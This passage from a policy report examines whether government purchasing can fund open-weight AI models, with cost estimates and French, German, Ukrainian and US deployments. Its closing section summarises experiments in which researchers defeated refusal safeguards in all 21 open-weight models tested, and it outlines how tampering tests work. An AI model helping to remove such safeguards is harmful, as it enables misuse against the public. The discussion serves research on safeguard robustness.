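An agency that uses an open-weight model can spend heavily on hosting, integration and support without paying anything towards training. Under a permissive licence, any company can sell those services without paying the developer. Public-sector demand for open-weight models can therefore grow a great deal without funding their development.

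The private market has the same gap. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes software developers' requests to many different models. Vaughan-Nichols reports in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) that open-weight models handled 56 percent of the gateway's tokens in August 2026 but accounted for only 14 percent of estimated spending. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and suppliers usually charge by the million.) Those shares imply that open-weight tokens cost about an eighth as much as closed-model tokens on average. The 14 percent probably overstates what the open-weight models' developers earned, since some of it may have gone to independent hosting companies. Vercel's customers are also not typical of governments.

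*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls open models "impure public goods". Everyone can use the same weights without using them up, but running them takes scarce chips and electricity. The paper compares open models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that readers have to pay a guide, while the writers go unpaid. A closed developer can also improve its next model with feedback from its users, whereas feedback on an open model stays with many separate hosts. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that promote publicly run AI, so they have an interest in concluding that governments should pay, but their account of the costs is sound.

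Open weights appeal to buyers partly because they don't have to pay the developer. A supplier can raise its price once a buyer is locked in, which economists call the hold-up problem. *Half a Century of Public Software Institutions* (Schwarz and Takhteyev, 2009) presents open source as a solution. With open weights, a ministry can protect itself by moving the same model to a cheaper host. But this also makes hosts compete, and the harder they compete, the less money is left for the developer.

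### Economic models of public support

Economists including Varian and Shapiro, Schmidt and Schnitzer, and Comino and Manenti studied public support for open source in the early 2000s, when the standard example was Linux. In *Public Subsidies for Open Source* (2003), Schmidt and Schnitzer start from three ways in which the software market differs from a textbook market. Software has large economies of scale, innovation is crucial, and users gain from choosing the same product as others (network effects) and lose from switching.

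*Open Source Software Subsidies and Network Compatibility in a Mixed Duopoly* (Pénard and Zeroukhi, 2013) summarizes a formal model in which an open and a closed program compete for customers with different tastes. In that model, public support for open source weakens the closed company's incentive to improve its product and lowers total welfare. The likely reason is that a better version costs the same to develop however many people buy it, so a company with fewer customers to win has less reason to develop one. This effect is probably slight for language models, because government offices are a small part of the market.

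Comino and Manenti (2005), in *Government Policies Supporting Open Source Software for the Mass Market*, are more favourable to mandates. They assume that many consumers have never heard of open-source programs, because the producers gain little from advertising them. Forcing public agencies, schools and universities to adopt open source may then raise welfare, and so may an information campaign, especially if it helps the market to settle on one standard. Paying consumers to adopt open source always lowers welfare. This case for a mandate depends on consumers not knowing about open source, but professional buyers of AI in 2026 have mostly heard of open-weight models. Comino, Manenti and Rossi (2006), in *On the role of public policies supporting Free/Open Source software*, favour lighter measures such as open standards and advice for IT managers.

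Pénard and Zeroukhi themselves find that the answer depends on whose gains the government counts. In their model, the open program is free and better than the closed one by an amount Δ, but installing it costs anything from nothing, for an expert, to c, for a complete beginner. If users of the two programs can exchange files freely, the best subsidy for each open-source user is:

s = (c − Δ) / 3

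Suppose that Δ is $10 and c is $100. Without a subsidy, the closed company charges $45, and 55 percent of users choose the open program. With the best subsidy, which is $30, the company cuts its price to $30, and 70 percent choose the open program. On average, per user, users gain about $24, the government spends $21, and the company loses about $11 of profit. The subsidy is worthwhile if only users and taxpayers count, but it does net harm if the company's profit is included. Many governments would ignore that profit because the big software companies are foreign, and European governments might treat American AI companies the same way.

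But Pénard and Zeroukhi also assume that the open-source community has no costs and that its program already exists. These assumptions are tolerable for a program that volunteers wrote years ago, but badly wrong for a frontier model, where the main question is whether anyone will pay to create the next one.

Other economists do let companies choose how much to invest, and they are wary of purchasing preferences for open source. Joinup (2013), the European Commission's site for sharing public-sector software, described a model by the economist von Engelhardt in which companies that share their code have little reason to compete on quality. They can end up in a "quality cartel" until enough closed competitors force them to improve. In the model, purchasing preferences move the mix of open and closed companies further from the best one, and governments would do better to supply open code themselves.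 VoxEU's *should governments promote open source software* points out that support for open source makes little sense if there is already too much of it. That is not the case at the AI frontier, where the four highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

The most relevant recent analysis, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), considers a market in which an established developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness, a customer adapts the model to its own needs, and a rival developer arrives later. Openness makes adaptation cheaper, which encourages use, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The customer also learns how to work with the first model, which gives it a reason to stay.

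If the customer learns little, the developer opens the model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness to retain the customer. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to increase use and can be more open again. A rule that forces full openness can make this last strategy unworkable. The developer then raises its fee, and the customer may adapt the model less despite the extra openness. Xu and colleagues call this the "openness trap".

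A small subsidy for using the model sometimes benefits everyone, but in other cases the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy and becomes less open. Governments can expect developers to respond to a policy by changing their prices and terms.

These warnings apply only partly to a purchasing preference for open weights. The trap can disappear if customers can apply what they learned from one model to another, and a ministry with a standard interface and its own test questions can carry over much of what it learned. A developer also can't keep a high fee on a model under an Apache licence, because other hosts would undercut it. The results therefore fit closed services and restrictive licences better. Xu and colleagues also hold the quality of the underlying model fixed, so their analysis does not cover whether to spend hundreds of millions training a better one.

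### Why developers release weights, and why they stop

Keeping a model closed brings in more money in the short run. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists API fees, subscriptions, and charges for customised versions as the sources of this revenue. A company that publishes its weights usually expects to earn the money elsewhere.

Chip makers have the simplest motive. Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, as Axios notes in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Cloud companies can give models away and charge for running them, as Alibaba does with its Qwen models. Other developers give away small or old models to attract customers to their paid services, a strategy that *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) compares to "freemium" software. The same paper suggests that openness helps Chinese companies compete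 under trade restrictions.

Meta, whose income comes mostly from advertising, had less to lose from giving models away. McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* (2026) lists what it could gain: outside improvements, influence over technical standards, and weaker competitors, since free models undercut companies that sell access to theirs. This is consistent with Lambardi's work on competition in innovation, in which a closed company has reason to switch to open source once it falls far enough behind the leader. If so, the motive should weaken as the company catches up, leaving it less reason to release open models at the frontier.

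Companies sometimes change how openly they release their models. Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. It later promised to release them but had not done so by early September, according to RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave its K3 model a more restrictive licence than K2. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, withheld those of GPT-3, and released an open-weight model again in 2025.

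Alibaba's case is the most instructive because the company did not give away its best models despite enormous demand for its open ones. People had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times by January 2026, and others had published more than 150,000 adapted versions by August. The newsletter AI Central reports that Alibaba began offering its most capable models only through a paid API in September 2025, while promising to keep releasing "developer-friendly sizes". It has since put a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion weights under an Apache licence, but not the version with 2.4 trillion.

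Safety is another reason to keep a model closed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has stressed that nobody can recall released weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it also has a commercial interest in keeping them closed.

### Four ways for a government to pay

A purchasing preference is a roundabout way to fund a model. The table compares it with three more direct methods.

| Method | What triggers payment to the developer | Who bears the risk of failure | Main weakness |
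|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing preference | Agencies buy the developer's own hosting or support | Developer | Other companies can take the business |
| Grant | The government approves a proposal | Government | The model may be late or poor |
| Advance purchase commitment | The developer releases a model that passes agreed tests | Developer | Needs a large, credible sum and good tests |
| Public training programme | The government pays for staff and computing | Government | Needs rare skills and constant renewal |

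A stronger government preference for open source may not pay for training open models. In *Why Open Source Software Matters for Government and Civic Tech*, Pollock (2016) proposed that tenders should either require open source or give it more than 30 percent of the points. That could easily decide which bid wins, but the winner might be a hosting company that did not help train the model.

Grants can provide money or time on public computers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends shared computing centres modelled on the EU's supercomputing programme, with priority for uses in the public interest. Grants can also come with openness requirements. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open model projects, recommends requiring publicly funded research to release its code, data, models and documentation. Tan and colleagues observe, however,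 that European programmes divided their computing time among so many national projects that none had enough for a frontier model.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to pay for a product that does not exist yet, provided it meets a specification. Donors have used one to encourage the supply of vaccines for poor countries, paying per dose. Payment per copy makes no sense for weights, so governments would have to pay for the release itself. They might offer $500 million for the first Apache-licensed model that scores within a set distance of the best closed model on secret tests. If nobody succeeded, they would pay nothing. However, only a company that can already raise the money for training could take part.

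A government has the most control over a model it trains itself. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare buying and building for governments, drawing on their work on SEA-LION in Singapore and Apertus in Switzerland. Buying access costs little at first, but the bill rises with use and the supplier can change its terms. Building requires chips, data and scarce specialists, and the model may be out of date within months. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot and shut it down because its advice was unreliable. Lu and colleagues also warn that a country that never trains models builds up "capability debt", which makes it harder to start later even if computing gets cheaper.

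Adapting an existing open-weight model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION team adapted a Llama model with 70 billion weights in about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly 1 percent of the 6.4 million that Llama 3 70B took to train. The team had trained its first models from scratch but stopped as frontier models grew, and later decided that it did not need to compete with the frontier because others kept releasing open models. This was sensible for Singapore, but it means that even governments that "build" models may depend on free releases from companies, and would struggle if those stopped.

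Lu and colleagues also suggest that a government could recover its costs by charging businesses for access to its model. It would lose most of that income if it published the weights.

### What one million officials would spend

Suppose that one million officials each make 20 requests a day, with 3,000 tokens per request, on 220 working days a year:

1,000,000 × 20 × 3,000 × 220 = 13.2 trillion tokens

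At $0.50 per million tokens, a reasonable price for a cheap model, this costs $6.6 million a year, or $6.60 per official. Mozilla puts the price of the best open model at 60 percent of the closed leader's, so if the closed leader costs $5 per million tokens, the open one costs $3.

AI agents could change the result much more than the price does. An agent works through a task in many steps, reading files and checking its own results, and may process hundreds of thousands of tokens per task. The table shows two levels of agent use. The last column assumes that agencies buy half of their tokens from the model's developer and that the developer keeps 30 percent of that money after paying for computing, which leaves 15 percent of the total for training. These percentages are guesses, and fairly generous ones, because many agencies may run the model themselves.

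| Daily use per official | Tokens a year | Cost at $0.50 per million | Cost at $3 per million | Left for training, at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 requests of 3,000 tokens | 13.2 trillion | $6.6m | $40m | $6m |
| 5 agent tasks of 200,000 tokens | 220 trillion | $110m | $660m | $99m |
| 20 agent tasks of 500,000 tokens | 2,200 trillion | $1.1bn | $6.6bn | $990m |

How this compares with the cost of training depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, a strong open-weight model from late 2024, and even the first row seems to cover that. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that all the computing for a model's development costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run, which would be $7 million to $22 million for V3, before salaries. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) attributes a cost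 of under $6 million to DeepSeek's later R1 model and concludes that expensive training is no longer necessary. This conclusion is too strong, because R1 was built on V3 and the figure leaves out the experiments behind both.

Grogan gives an estimate of about $500 million for GPT-4.5, a closed OpenAI model from early 2025. Ordinary chat by a million officials would contribute about 1 percent of that each year. Usage in the middle row would contribute a fifth, and usage in the last row would pay for almost two such models. Amodei predicted in 2024 that a single training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. If he was right, even the amount in the last row would fall far short of paying for one run. But OpenAI used less computing to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so costs have not simply risen with every model.

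The case in the last row is possible but demanding, since any finance ministry would question spending $6,600 a year per official. It may also not last, because competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, which reduces the developer's 30 percent.

Governments already spend sums of the right size on AI, mostly outside ordinary purchasing. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the budget of India's national AI programme at about $1.14 billion. This is about 170 times the yearly bill for basic chat and more than twice the estimate for GPT-4.5, but it also has to pay for computing centres and AI tools in many languages. The EU hopes to mobilise €2 billion for its open-source strategy, which comes to less than €300 million a year for software of all kinds.

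### When public demand would be enough

A developer makes two decisions, and public money can affect either. It will train a model if it expects to earn back the cost. Once it has trained the model, that cost is gone whatever it does next, and it will publish the weights if:

payment for release + other benefits of openness > income lost by publishing

Suppose that a finished model would earn $800 million as a closed service but only $500 million with public weights, because other hosts would take some of the customers. If openness brings the developer $100 million in chip sales, standards and reputation, governments would have to pay it a little over $200 million to release the weights. That is much less than the cost of training a frontier model. The payment would also fall with time, since a model loses most of its commercial value when better ones appear. But a government that waits for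 the price to fall gets a model that is no longer at the frontier, and other open models may have caught up with it by then. Mozilla estimates the lag between open and closed models at about four months.

A purchasing preference contributes to this sum only if agencies need a model near the frontier and pay its developer for hosting, support or the release itself. Developers plan training runs many months ahead, so they need signed contracts that last several years. They cannot borrow against a policy that a new majority can drop, as happened in Munich.

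Several governments would probably have to act together, but each would have an incentive to let the others pay. If ten countries agree to pay $50 million each for a $500 million release and one withdraws, it still gets the model. Blind and Schubert found that small countries face a similar temptation with ordinary open-source software. An advance commitment could reduce the problem by making each country's payment depend on the others', but it would not remove the incentive never to join.

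An ordinary preference would most plausibly matter by swaying companies that already have other reasons to publish. A cloud company undecided about publishing its next model might do so for an extra $100 million a year in government hosting revenue. The middle row of the table shows that one million officials with agents could provide that much revenue, though not that much profit. For a company that depends on selling access to its best model, the same $100 million would rarely make up for the customers it would lose by publishing that model.

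## Which AI models governments use and pay for

France offers the best evidence of how a government chooses between open and closed models. Its administration runs open-weight models through one shared service and a commercial French model through another, and has published details of both services.

### Albert, the French state's open-weight service

French administrations started with small open models that they fine-tuned themselves. AgentPublic, their shared page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, lists two early models in the Albert family. DINUM, the state's digital directorate, built one on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Paris company Mistral and the other on the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The tax administration adapted Llama 2 to summarise amendments.

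Albert has since become a service that connects the state's own programs to a changing set of models. The table lists the main language models in its catalogue, DINUM's *Modèles disponibles*, as of October 2026. Some use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed to run a large model.

| Model | Developer | Weights (used per token) | Licence | Role in the service |
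|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117bn (5.1bn) | Apache 2.0 | Complex tasks |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral | 24bn (all) | Apache 2.0 | Moderately complex tasks, images |
| Gemma 4 | Google | 31bn (all) | Apache 2.0 | On trial to replace Mistral Small |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral | 9bn (all) | Apache 2.0 | Simple tasks |
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | 31bn (3.3bn) | Apache 2.0 | Writing code |
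| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 284bn (13bn) | MIT | On trial to replace Qwen3-Coder |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 128bn (all) | Modified MIT | Partner ministries only, on request |

DINUM scheduled the switch to DeepSeek for 31 October and the switch to Gemma for 1 December. Gemma, an American model, would replace a French one as the standard mid-sized model, so DINUM seems to care little about national origin when the weights are free and run under its control. DINUM is more careful about DeepSeek's model, which it says may censor some answers and recommends only for code.

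Programs can request "openweight-medium" from Albert, for example, and receive whichever model DINUM currently offers under that name. DINUM can therefore replace a model without anyone rewriting a program, although the new model may still need testing. This supports the argument that models are much easier to replace than desktop systems, and means no model developer can count on DINUM continuing to use its model.

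Computing power is a tighter limit. A program with limited production access can send 50 requests a minute to gpt-oss-120b. The document-search tool described earlier, with 10,000 users, would need more than 300 a minute at its busiest.

OpenAI can be in the catalogue even though the government does not want it as a supplier for some sensitive work, because the state can run a downloaded model without a contract with OpenAI or sending it any data. On 18 August 2026, after a cyberattack on the tax administration, the minister David Amiel said that a project to find weaknesses in state systems would use "sovereign" suppliers such as Mistral. That rules out OpenAI, according to Brandsit's *France is focusing on sovereignty and domestic artificial intelligence* (2026).

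### A closed French model for a million officials

In November 2025, the finance ministry and DINUM signed an agreement to test Mistral's proprietary models. Under the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion*, DINUM would run the trial until June 2026 with the French cloud provider Outscale, on dedicated machines. The machines had to meet SecNumCloud, a French security standard that also requires protection from non-European laws. DINUM promised an assistant based on Mistral Medium 3 or a later version. The Medium models were closed at the time. The finance ministry capped its contribution at €129,849. The trial was meant to guide purchasing decisions from mid-2026.

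DINUM distributed 10,000 licences starting in December. On 16 June 2026, the government opened the assistant to about one million state employees, Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026) reported.

The evaluation, *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), appeared the same month. DITP, the directorate for public-sector reform, carried it out with social scientists from several research institutes. The team surveyed testers at the finance and justice ministries, interviewed 19 of them and held three focus groups with a total of 33.

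Of the testers who answered the survey, 75 percent found the assistant useful for their job, 66 percent thought it saved them time, and 65 percent would recommend it to a colleague. Half of those who answered a question about frequency used it at least once a week. Because of the assistant, 56 percent said they used "non-sovereign" tools such as ChatGPT less often at work, but 57 percent said that other AI tools met their needs better.

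These percentages probably make the assistant look better than it is. Senior grades made up 86 percent of the sample, and only a fifth of the testers were beginners with generative AI. Responses to the finance ministries' surveys fell from 1,359 in December to 465 in June, and people who had lost interest were presumably less likely to reply.

The focus groups included a small experiment. Each participant wrote an e-mail and a summary of a document, in either order, doing the first task without the assistant and the second with it. Two independent markers graded the work out of 20.

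| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Mark without AI | Mark with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a chain of e-mails | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summary of a six-page document | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 14.15 | 15.43 |

The assistant cut the time spent on e-mails by about 12 percent and on summaries by 16 percent, and the work got slightly better marks. But there were only 33 volunteers, so about 16 people did each task with the assistant and about 16 without it, and one or two slow writers could noticeably change the averages. DITP itself warns against generalising these results to the whole civil service.

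The evaluation has a larger gap for the choice between open and closed models, because it did not give any group an open-weight model in the same interface. Officials might have been just as satisfied with gpt-oss-120b, which the state already ran, or they might have returned to ChatGPT. Repeating the experiment with both models would have cost very little and answered this question, which matters most for purchasing.

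### How much officials used it

DINUM reports that 10,000 users sent *L'Assistant* more than half a million messages and uploaded 150,000 documents in its first six months. That is about 50 messages per user, or one every two working days. The demand calculation in the previous section assumed 20 requests per user per day, more than 40 times as many.

At the rate of the trial, one million officials would send about 100 million messages a year. With 3,000 tokens per message and a price of $3 per million tokens, the bill would be:

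100,000,000 × 3,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $900,000

If each uploaded document added another 10,000 tokens, the bill would double to about $1.8 million. Either sum is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. Use may grow as the assistant gains functions, and agents could multiply it. But the trial's users were more enthusiastic about AI than most officials, so average use could also fall when everyone has access.

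Wider spending figures are larger but still modest. Over the three years from 2023 to 2025, three state inspectorates counted AI commitments of €26.2 million by government departments, €18.7 million by the employment agency France Travail and €8.7 million by DINUM (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026, *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*). This averages about €18 million a year and covers whole projects, not just models. The inspectors also found that ministries were developing separate assistants for the same general tasks. A combined contract would give the state more bargaining power and be more attractive to a developer than a dozen small ones.

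The French government has since announced an extra €655 million for AI. According to The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*, this money also covers computing capacity, research and support for businesses. Only a small part may therefore reach the developer of the assistant's model.

### Sovereignty without public weights

The trial shows that a domestic supplier can meet a government's idea of sovereignty without publishing its model. According to The Next Web, "sovereign" in the French plan means a tool that France builds and hosts under its own control. DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026) links the word to controlled servers and French or European tools. In testimony to the Assemblée nationale, DINUM also named immunity from foreign law and the ability to replace components. A closed Mistral model on certified French servers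 can meet all these criteria if the state has another model ready, which it does.

The arrangement was close to restricted weight access because the model ran on machines reserved for the state, but the agreement does not give the state its own copy of the weights. If Mistral withdrew the model, officials would have to switch to another.

A member of parliament has questioned whether the assistant is as sovereign as the government claims. In a written question to the Assemblée nationale, the deputy pointed out that Mistral's main investors are not European and that the government had not disclosed where it would host the final assistant. The objection about investors is serious because they can sell the company or change its strategy. Open weights would protect the state better against that, because it could keep running the last version it had downloaded, although they would not guarantee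 access to later versions.

In April 2026, near the end of the trial, Mistral AI announced the release of Medium 3.5 with downloadable weights. The licence is not fully open source because it has exceptions for companies with high revenue, according to The Decoder. Mistral had released Large 3 and Small 4 under the Apache licence. Albert now treats the name of an older Medium model, from August 2025, as an alias for Medium 3.5, so programs that request the closed model may be receiving the open-weight one. DINUM has not published which version the assistant runs.

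The timing is the only evidence that French purchasing led to this release. The state had already agreed to use the closed version, so it had not made public weights a condition, and Mistral had released many open models before. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) already lists the model as deprecated and directs new users to Mistral Large 4.

French customs has also built an assistant with Mistral and Outscale that lets staff ask questions about the new customs code in ordinary language (Le Monde Informatique, *Les douanes lancent un assistant IA avec Mistral et Outscale*). France can buy AI domestically because Mistral, a capable developer, is based in Paris. A country without such a developer has to use a foreign closed service, use a foreign open-weight model, or invest heavily in developing its own.

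### Germany, Ukraine and the United States

Germany's federal administration mostly runs open models from outside Europe. Fraunhofer FOKUS found that, because the administration has developed systems in-house, it does not need proprietary products from large technology companies for many typical tasks. Officials use AI mainly as an aid, so the administration could keep working if the models failed. This makes dependence less worrying, but it also suggests that officials could wait a long time for a better model.

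The German government said in July 2026 that it would like to use European models in the long run (*Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle*, 2026). In October the digital ministry denied that it had stopped a project with Mistral and the German software company SAP (heise online, *Digitalministerium stellt klar*, 2026). As in France, the official aim is mainly to get models from European suppliers, and those models could be open or closed.

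Ukraine chose Google's Gemma, an American open-weight model, as the basis for its national model and was fine-tuning it in early 2026. Oleksandr Bornyakov, then acting digital minister, explained the choice in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), writing that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". This is a sensible use of open weights for a country at war with limited money, and a closed service would not give it the same control.

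In the United States, closed developers have competed for government users on price. In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced offers of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude for $1 per agency for a year. It added Meta's Llama models to its programme the next month. At $1, a closed service costs an agency less than the hardware needed to run a free model. The $1 prices are introductory, and the developers presumably hope that agencies will come to depend on their services before renewal.

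The table brings together the deployments described above and the Schleswig-Holstein pilot from the section on lasting migrations.

| Country | System | Model | Open or closed | Host | Users | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Shared assistant, trial | Mistral Medium 3 or later | Closed at the start | Outscale, dedicated | 10,000 | December 2025 to June 2026 |
| France | Shared assistant, full launch | Mistral, version unpublished | Unclear | SecNumCloud provider | Open to about 1 million | Since June 2026 |
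| France | Albert | Several, including gpt-oss-120b | Almost all open-weight | Unpublished | Unpublished | October 2026 |
| France | Customs assistant | Mistral, version unpublished | Unclear | Outscale | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Germany | Federal systems | Mainly non-European open models | Open-weight | Own hardware | Unpublished | Current |
| Germany | LLMoin, Schleswig-Holstein | Unpublished | Unclear | European | 1,000 in the pilot | 2026 |
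| Ukraine | National language model | Adapted Gemma | Open-weight base | Unpublished | In development | February 2026 |
| United States | ChatGPT and Claude offers | OpenAI and Anthropic models | Closed | Supplier's service | Open to federal agencies | August 2025 |

### Models that governments pay to build

Some governments also pay for new models. Germany's economics ministry supported the Soofi project with €20 million until the end of July 2026, according to KI Bundesverband (2025), the German AI industry association. A consortium of German research institutes and start-ups developed Soofi, whose first model appeared in June 2026. Richardson (2026) reports in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 2* that a German state secretary presented an open model called "SOPHIE" at a United Nations event that month. This is almost certainly Soofi, though Richardson describes it as built by the government.

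The first model, Soofi S, has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, mostly German and English. The Soofi consortium is testing it with industrial partners and had not released it for general use by July, but plans to publish the weights and documentation of the training and data. DFKI, a research institute in the consortium, says the base model matches or beats international models of similar size in German and English.

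"Similar size" is an important qualification. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full name as Soofi S 30B-A3B, which indicates that the model uses about 3 billion weights for each token. The formula gives 6 × 3 billion × 27 trillion, or about 5 × 10²³ operations. This is about 5 percent of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, which most frontier models exceed. Soofi S may be very useful to a German company, but it adds little to what people can already do with open weights.

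Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released a larger model, Apertus, in September 2025. Its biggest version has 70 billion weights, uses all of them for every token, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still below the threshold. Apertus is fully open because it has an Apache licence and its developers published the training code and documented the data. The Netherlands allocated €13.5 million to GPT-NL, a Dutch model trained on lawfully obtained data. None of these projects has a frontier developer's budget. Soofi's €20 million is about 4 percent of the estimated cost of GPT-4.5.

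South Korea is more ambitious. In August 2025 its science ministry selected five teams, led by companies such as LG and SK Telecom, and offered them chips, data and help with recruitment. The aim was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign models, and regular evaluations would eliminate the weaker teams. A programme like this could finance a release near the frontier, because the state pays before the model exists and several companies add their own money. It is also an industrial policy, so it can be justified without a purchasing preference for open source.

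The Tony Blair Institute says that building national models from scratch is often inefficient for medium-sized countries, because the models soon fall behind. It prefers that governments adapt existing open models and spend the money on skills, data and tools. This is good advice for a country that only wants useful services, but following it leaves the country as dependent on companies' free releases as Singapore is.

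### The gap between open and closed models

Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A chart reproduced by the Tony Blair Institute in February also showed open models behind, but catching up. It used a capability index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. A single overall figure doesn't show how much the gap varies by task. An open model can match a closed one at summarising but fail much more often at a task with fifty steps.

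Governments are usually more than four months behind, because they do not run the best open models. In October 2026, the largest general-purpose model available to all of Albert's users was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. Mistral Small 3.2 was even older. Hardware is part of the reason, since a model with a trillion weights needs roughly ten times as much chip memory as one the size of gpt-oss-120b.

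For routine office work, the gap probably has little effect on demand. A model that drafts an acceptable letter today will still do so next year, and an agency can keep using it for free. Agencies that are satisfied with an old release don't need a new one, which is a problem for a developer that hopes to finance its next model through government demand.

For software development, however, the French state has accepted closed tools. DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), dated 3 December, sets rules for using AI to write the state's software. Agencies currently use models they host themselves, open-source tools connected to a state service such as Albert, and commercial products. The rules prohibit commercial tools outside controlled infrastructure wherever sensitive information might be exposed, and make them a secondary option elsewhere.

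DINUM considered a general ban on commercial tools impractical because no shared state service was as good and a ban would have driven developers to use the tools secretly. Some were already doing so, and a few paid for them themselves. DINUM's view is strong evidence that quality can outweigh a preference for sovereign or open tools, since DINUM runs the alternative. It still wants commercial use to decline as its own service improves, and requires that tools and models remain replaceable.

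If the capability gap between open and closed models narrowed, agencies would therefore use open weights more, mainly for demanding jobs such as programming. If the gap widened, they would make more exceptions for closed models in those jobs, while routine drafting would change little. Only the demanding jobs require open models near the frontier, and closed competitors are strongest in those same jobs.

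### Can demand rest on foreign releases?

Most governments that use open weights depend on developers in the United States or China. Chinese models accounted for 50 to 60 percent of new adoption of open models in the months before February 2026, compared with 25 to 30 percent for American ones, according to the Tony Blair Institute. These figures cover all users, and the Chinese share is probably lower among governments, especially where agencies ban Chinese models. But France has chosen models from Alibaba and DeepSeek for code.

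Access to foreign closed models can also end suddenly. In 2026 a US order temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. A ministry abroad that used them would have had to find a replacement at once, whereas an agency with downloaded weights could have kept running its model. Events like this strengthen the case for open weights, but also for domestic suppliers, including those with closed models.

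Alibaba and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, already release their best models less freely than before, and the Chinese government could limit releases further. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

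The exemption protects models that people can already download. Simpler licensing offers less protection, because the government can still refuse a developer a licence and could tighten the rules for a particularly capable model. For now, the draft suggests that China wants to keep exporting open models, which spread its technology and influence. China could change that policy if it no longer serves its interests.

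If Chinese companies stopped releasing open-weight models, governments could keep their existing systems but would lose access to the best free new models. Albert's catalogue contains American and French alternatives for almost every task, and its generic model names would make switching easy. Demand for the old Chinese models could last for years, though they would gradually fall behind, first in programming and other work that needs agents. Agencies that pay nothing to DeepSeek or Alibaba also have no way to persuade them to keep releasing models.

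### What the purchases show, and what the records hide

In the records above, governments readily use open-weight models, but when they pay a model's developer, they usually pay for something other than open weights. France arranged a trial of a closed model from Mistral, and the American offers were for closed services. Germany and Ukraine used models that were already free. Only the publicly funded projects paid developers to produce open models, and most of those models are far from the frontier. None of these cases shows a developer publishing a frontier model because agencies had promised to buy it.

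The records lack the most important figures, which are how much the state pays in total and how much it uses each model. The finance ministry's cap covers one contribution to the French trial, not Mistral's total revenue from it, and the price of the full service is unknown. DINUM publishes Albert's models and limits but not how many tokens each model processes, so an outsider can't tell whether gpt-oss-120b handles most of the state's work or almost none of it.

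Public lists also favour projects that governments want to publicise, such as sovereign assistants. They may miss closed models added without an announcement to office software that a ministry already licenses. Unofficial use is even harder to count. Cunéo and colleagues cite a survey in which 40 percent of local government staff used AI tools without permission, and most of these tools were presumably consumer services. Closed models therefore probably account for a larger share of government use than the published deployments suggest.

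The new French rules require agencies to report their use of commercial AI tools to the state's digital directorate every six months, which will improve the records of AI use in programming. Agencies do not have to report their use of self-hosted models in the same way, so France may soon have fairly precise figures on its developers' use of closed tools but still have to guess at their use of open ones.

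## Experiments on how well safeguards in open weights resist tampering

Public demand for open-weight models would add little risk of misuse if the safeguards in the published weights resisted tampering. In a 2026 experiment, researchers defeated the refusals of all 21 open-weight models they tested. Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better, but the clearest successes are in small models, and an attacker can still supply the missing information.

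### How a tampering test works

Testers first measure how a released model responds to harmful requests. They then try to defeat its safeguards with a fixed amount of computing, data and working time, and measure again. They also check the model's ordinary abilities, because tampering may damage a model so that it complies with every request but gives wrong answers.

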